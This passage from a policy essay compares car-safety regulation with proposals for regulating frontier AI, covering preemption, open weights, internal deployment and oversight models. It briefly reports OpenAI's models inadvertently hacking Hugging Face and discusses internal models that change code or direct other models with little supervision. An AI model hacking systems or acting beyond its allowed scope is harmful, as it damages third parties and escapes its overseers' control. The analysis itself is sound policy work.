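| SELF DRIVE Act (original text) | The power to ban the sale of driving software that has a safety case, and to require crash reports | A safety case, which NHTSA could ask to see |
| Truck and bus bill | Stricter rules that federal officials find useless, incompatible with federal rules or too great a burden on commerce | A safety case showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver |
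| House AI draft | Laws aimed at the development of AI models, for three years | Steps against catastrophic risks, disclosure and audits every six months |
| Senate AI draft | State AI laws that the federal law overrides | A duty of care, with a government power to block unsafe models |

The truck and bus bill takes the least power from the states. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that federal officials would have to consider each state rule separately, under a procedure they have seldom used. The Senate draft would replace state laws and create the strongest federal power, but only an agency with enough experts could use that power well.

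### Whether to displace state rules before a federal standard exists

Supporters of early preemption think waiting is too risky. In their R Street Institute commentary, Frazier and Thierer warn that the United States could lose its position in AI because of inconsistent state laws, which they think have already held back driverless cars. They compare the situation to the Articles of Confederation, the weak system of national government that the US Constitution replaced. They would still let states pass laws that support a national policy, such as laws for AI literacy programs.

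Their argument is stronger for AI models than for cars. California's freeway ban left Arizona free to decide the rules for its own freeways, though Waymo chose to stop driving on those too. But a frontier developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California makes the developer change how it trains that model, people in Texas get the changed version without having had a say in the law.

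Opponents reply that preemption would take effect at once, while the federal standard might take many years. NHTSA's record gives them good reason to worry. The agency could miss the SELF DRIVE Act's 2027 deadline without penalty, and the standard would require little more than a safety case. States would lose the power to ban a vehicle before the federal government had a test of whether it could drive.

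The order also affects what companies want. While states can impose different rules, a company that dislikes the patchwork has a reason to help NHTSA finish a national standard. If Congress displaces the state rules first, the company already has what it wanted and may prefer that NHTSA never finish the standard. The 1966 Act avoids this problem for performance standards because a state loses its power to set its own only when a federal standard takes effect.

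Under the 1966 arrangement, though, companies could face conflicting state rules indefinitely if NHTSA never finished its own rules. The House AI draft offers one possible compromise, since the states would regain their powers after three years unless Congress renewed the preemption. But three years is a long time in AI, and the states would meanwhile gain no experience in regulating model development. Case-by-case review, as in the truck and bus bill, seems better because it could remove a state rule that does real damage to interstate business and leave useful ones in place.

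For cars, Congress could also give NHTSA the power that California used in November, and do so before Congress takes that power away from the states. With that power and enough investigators to use it, the agency could have taken Waymo's cars off freeways in every state, without relying on the company to extend California's ban.

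## How general AI differs from a car

NHTSA has had trouble with driving software, but its job is easier than an AI regulator's would be. It knows what a car is for, it can count crashes, and it can make a company repair the cars it has sold. An AI regulator could not rely on any of these. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examined four British and European systems of regulation, including those for online platforms and financial services, and concluded that governments cannot simply copy existing systems to regulate AI that acts on its own. If that is right, some of the lessons from cars could do harm. Several differences between cars and general AI each weaken a different lesson.

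### No single task and no stated conditions

A robotaxi has one task and a stated operational design domain, so NHTSA can break driving into behavioral competencies and debate with engineers whether the list is complete. A general AI model may write a children's story, draft a contract and look for bugs in hospital software. Nobody could list competencies for all the tasks such a model can do, and even a very long list would omit uses that people come up with later.

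Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that when a system is built for one task, testers know what to measure, can cover the situations the system will meet, and can repeat each other's results. Testers of a general model lose these advantages. They fall back on measuring broad abilities such as reasoning, using questions that often bear little resemblance to real work. A customer can also change the model's behavior after testing by training it further or giving it new instructions, as if each buyer of a car replaced the steering after NHTSA had tested it.

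This is a strong argument against a general certificate of competence for AI, but it doesn't rule out a short list of things a model must not do, like the specific failures that a legislature could treat as defects.

Another reply is to give AI an operational design domain. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes that assessors first establish which field a system is for, who will use it, how they will access it, whom it might treat unfairly and which assets it could damage. They would then check combinations of these answers for hazards. A model for several fields would need a separate assessment for each. Khlaaf lists 17 fields, from law to human health.

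This would work well for a hospital that wants software to examine photographs of skin, but badly for a public chatbot, whose domain would cover nearly everything. A domain defined by topic is also harder to enforce than one defined by driving conditions. A car's software can stay off above 30 miles per hour, but a chatbot would have to detect that a question about a fictional chemist is really a request for instructions to make a real chemical.

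### Harms that are hard to count and may be very large

A car crash leaves visible damage and often a police report. Officials can divide the number of crashes by the miles driven and compare the rate with that of human drivers. They can't measure many AI harms this way. A programmer may accept AI-written code with a security hole that a thief finds two years later. Someone cheated by a cloned voice may never learn which company's software produced it. Deliberate misuse also lacks a clear baseline. Criminals wrote convincing emails before they had AI, so a regulator would need to know how many more people they cheat with its help.

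Frazier and Thierer's advice to judge by real-world results is therefore harder to apply to AI, and a reporting system modeled on NHTSA's would miss more, though it would still catch some serious failures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. A break-in like this has a victim and a date and usually leaves computer records, so officials can investigate it much as they would a crash.

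The possible size of the harm is a bigger problem than its visibility. Suppose a regulator acts after the third incident of a given kind. If each incident is a car crash that kills one person, three people die before the regulator acts. Now suppose that one AI incident in a thousand kills 10,000 people and the other 999 kill nobody. That is an average of ten deaths per incident, or 30 deaths before the regulator acts. But there is a 99.7 percent chance that the first three incidents kill nobody, in which case the regulator would probably conclude that the problem was minor.

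Relying on accidents for lessons therefore does more harm with AI than with cars, and small accidents may give little warning of a large one. This weakens the case for releasing AI systems first and fixing them later. Wang and colleagues generally prefer to regulate how people use AI, but they accept that remedies after the fact may be inadequate where the damage could be catastrophic or irreversible.

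People who think a catastrophe very unlikely will give this argument less weight. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers the odds fairly low and is cautious about new rules. Cars also carry some of this kind of risk, since someone who took over a company's update system could send bad software to thousands of vehicles in one night. The SELF DRIVE Act would address that risk in advance by requiring a cybersecurity plan, even though it leaves most driving faults to later enforcement.

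### Published weights cannot be recalled

Waymo can repair its whole fleet because it controls every car. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, since anyone can copy the files and run them without telling the developer.

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released the full weights of a model close to the best in the world. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by November 4, 2026, and they became public on that date, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot first reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

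*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model got better at hacking as its general training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training, then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with that material took control of the target within three attempts in 90.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 81 percent for the version meant for publication. The removal doubled the failure rate, but anyone with the weights can try to train the missing skill back in.

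Moonshot argues that its model adds little to the danger because it is weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that defenders can use it to check old code that rarely gets a security review. These points are reasonable, but Moonshot doesn't address the ability to cut off people who misuse a model. OpenAI said in September that it would at first give only trusted testers access to the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI can end that access if a tester abuses it, which Moonshot can't do once someone has downloaded its model.

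Recall is close to useless once a model's weights are published, which strengthens the case for checking the model before publication. A government can still restrict access to a very large model afterward. A model with three trillion parameters takes up 1.5 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter, far more than the memory of a home computer, so most people will use it through cloud companies. A government can order those companies to stop offering it, but that would not stop a determined attacker who has enough hardware or an account with a foreign cloud company.

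Publishing a model's weights also has an advantage for regulators, who can then test the model for as long as they want without the developer's permission, just as NHTSA can test a car from a dealer.

### Powerful models at work before release

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, but both are moving their own systems to newer standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

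Federal car law applies mainly when a car is sold. Under a similar law for AI, neither company would have had any legal duty to the government at this stage, and even a strict requirement for approval before release would have applied too late to cover the discovery. Both companies reported what they had found, but a less responsible developer could have kept quiet.

This will probably happen again because developers will use their most advanced systems inside their own companies first, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why internal use can carry more risk than public use. Employees often work with versions that comply with any request, and they may let a model change the company's code, start training runs or direct other models. No customers or journalists are there to notice when something goes wrong.

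Kwon and Casper also compared how four sets of rules treat internal use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both mention it and require quarterly summaries, but neither defines how extensive the use must be, and no outsider checks the summaries. The EU's AI Act seems to cover systems that companies put into service for their own use, except those made solely for scientific research. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the government enforce the rules only when a developer released a system to outsiders.

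California's permits for automated driving are a better guide here than federal car law. California requires them even if a company never sells a car or a ride, because its software can already hurt people on public roads. An AI law could likewise apply as soon as a developer lets a model act on the internet or run experiments with little supervision. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes a milder proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

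The boundary would be harder to define than the edge of a public road. Lorica thinks it is practical, at least in principle, to evaluate an internal model before it helps build its successor, but he asks who would set the criteria. He also asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline would count as self-improving AI. A company might sincerely believe it had not crossed the boundary.

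Publishing the evidence is also riskier with AI than with cars. NHTSA can publish a crash report without teaching anyone how to cause a crash, but a full account of the cryptographic weaknesses could help attackers exploit them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, two former federal AI officials and a colleague warn that a body with access to every leading company's unreleased models would become a prime target for spies. Such a body would need far better security than NHTSA has needed and would have to keep some of its most important findings secret.

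### Abilities that change faster than rules

A driving standard can take ten years to write and still be useful, because the task hardly changes. School buses will probably still stop with their lights flashing in 2036, so a test of how automated cars respond to them will measure something important even if NHTSA finishes it late. The dangerous abilities of general AI, however, change from year to year. Someone writing a standard in early 2023 might have focused on chatbots that make things up and ignored agents that break into other companies' computers.

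Amodei describes the resulting dilemma in his June essay. A few years ago, most policymakers saw AI as another consumer app. Even those who expected much more didn't know what form its effects would take, so they could not easily have designed the right rules. Anthropic and others mostly asked for measures that would keep options open, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. Amodei now considers these insufficient.

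Numerical thresholds also become outdated. Wang and colleagues note that developers can now match the best systems with much less computing power, so a law that covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount will gradually miss capable ones. A detailed performance standard like NHTSA's therefore looks unpromising for AI. Rules about access and reporting should last longer, because a legislature can require a developer to admit an assessor or report a break-in without naming any particular ability.

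General AI differs from cars partly in degree. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and regulation, found that rules for driving software also tend to lag behind the technology. Governments are often unsure how binding rules would affect the market, so they issue voluntary guidelines instead, as NHTSA did in 2017.

### What driving software and AI models share

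General AI shares the features that caused NHTSA the most trouble. One is that the product, or the world around it, changes after it is sold. In her IEEE Spectrum essay, Cummings sees the same weakness in language models and driving software, since a language model can't learn about something new until people have written about it often enough. Adjustable permissions like NHTSA's operational authorizations would therefore suit AI better than a permanent license.

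With AI, as with automated cars, the developer holds most of the evidence. NHTSA depended on Cruise for an account of its crash, and METR depends on Anthropic for records of how its models behave. The problem can be worse for AI. Reed and colleagues point out that the company a regulator supervises may lack the relevant knowledge because suppliers hold much of it. A bank that uses an AI agent, for example, may know very little about how the developer trained it.

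A mistake in driving software is also present in every car that runs it, so it can endanger far more people than one careless driver can. Similarly, a wording that gets past the safeguards of one copy of an AI model will probably get past those of the others. Sometimes a whole industry shares a fault. Cummings notes that phantom braking has affected cars from many makers. A regulator that learns of a fault at one company should therefore ask the others about it immediately. However, a single good repair can fix every copy the developer still controls.

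Finally, governments that regulate either technology worry about falling behind other countries. The survey on automated vehicles found that some keep their rules lax, hoping to lead in the technology. In an R Street Institute commentary, Frazier and Thierer describe an "AI Cold War" with China and credit part of China's progress in driverless cars to national policies that leave room for local experiments.

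This worry is reasonable, since a rival could have found the cryptographic weaknesses first, but it doesn't always favor lighter rules. Anthropic and OpenAI note that American companies aren't the only ones doing this research, and conclude that everyone should replace the vulnerable cryptography quickly. If other countries will soon have the same abilities, early testing at home is more valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare.

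### Regulating AI use by use

Some people draw a different lesson from cars, which is to regulate what people do with AI and not the models themselves. NHTSA regulates vehicles, including those that contain neural networks, but not neural networks in general. In the same way, the FDA could regulate AI that diagnoses patients, and bank regulators could regulate AI that decides on loans. Lorica's default is to apply existing laws within each industry like this.

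Wang and colleagues give the most careful argument for this approach. The same model raises quite different concerns when it writes children's stories than when it drafts contracts. A rule that covers both uses can refer only to what they have in common, such as the model's size or computing power, and these are weak indicators of either danger. Such a rule may burden a harmless climate model and miss a small program that spreads lies.

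Rules that target a particular technology also encourage companies to switch to another. The European Union restricted crops altered by a particular method of genetic engineering, so seed producers used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations instead. Wang and colleagues think the resulting crops may be at least as risky.

Regulating by use has practical advantages as well. A medical regulator already knows how often doctors make a particular mistake, so it has the human baseline that general AI lacks. It can also write a list of competencies, because it covers a single task.

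But some of the worst uses have no regulator. Someone who wants to make a pathogen won't seek an agency's approval. A developer that uses its own model to build the next one may not belong to any regulated industry either, so the approach would miss most internal use.

A fault in a model that many industries share could also escape all of their regulators. Car regulators faced a similar problem with Takata, which supplied many carmakers with airbag inflators that could explode. Recalls in the United States eventually covered about 67 million of its airbags. Each carmaker was responsible for its own vehicles, but they were all competing for the same replacement parts. In 2015 NHTSA dealt with Takata directly and set priorities for repairs across a dozen carmakers. A general model that hospitals, banks and software companies build into their products is also a shared part, but no hospital regulator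 can make the developer fix it for everyone.

The comparison with airbags is limited because a carmaker doesn't rebuild the inflator. A company that trains a general model further may change it so much that, as Wang and colleagues warn, a court can't easily tell whose work caused the harm.

They therefore allow for rules on the models themselves only when regulating uses is impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rule outweigh the damage it does. Help with biological weapons probably meets these conditions, but biased hiring software probably doesn't, because employment law already covers it. On this reading, sector regulators would handle most AI, and a few rules would apply to the most capable models regardless of how people use them.

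### Aviation, medicine and other rival models

If cars are a poor comparison, another industry may be a better one, and medicine is the most popular alternative. In May 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus asked a Senate panel for a safety review like the FDA's before companies deploy AI widely. OpenAI made a fairly similar request in September 2026. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company wants independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory evaluation before deployment.

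Kwon and Casper point to an earlier stage of drug regulation, which deals better with internal use. Before first testing a new drug on people, a company must send the FDA its plans and normally wait 30 days, and the FDA can stop the trial. An AI developer could similarly be required to submit its plans before giving a new model wide powers inside the company. The final approval stage fits AI less well. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, though doctors may then prescribe it for others, and nearly every use of a general model would be like those unapproved uses.

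Khlaaf points to aviation, where the FAA certifies a particular design against requirements for that type of aircraft rather than certifying "vehicles" in general. The FAA model suits AI better than it suited cars in one respect, because there are few frontier developers, just as there are few airliner makers. But the FAA can also hold makers to a numerical limit. A failure that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate failure rates for many parts from long experience. Khlaaf warns that such methods suit parts that fail at random, whereas software fails because of its design. The 737 MAX also showed that the reliability of an approval depends on what the company tells the regulator.

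In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the brokerage industry funds and a federal agency supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of deployment in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. A review that begins 30 days before release would also miss months of internal use.

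In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes a new federal commission, with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one model and five members whom he would like to protect from political pressure. He doubts, however, that the Supreme Court would now let Congress make such a body independent of the president. Kwon and Casper mention a more useful feature of nuclear regulation, inspectors who work at the plant and can see its monitoring data as it runs. This is the closest precedent for the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan, and it covers the period before release, which car regulation mostly leaves out. But engineers have studied the dangers of reactors for decades, while AI evaluators would have to discover many of the dangers as they worked.
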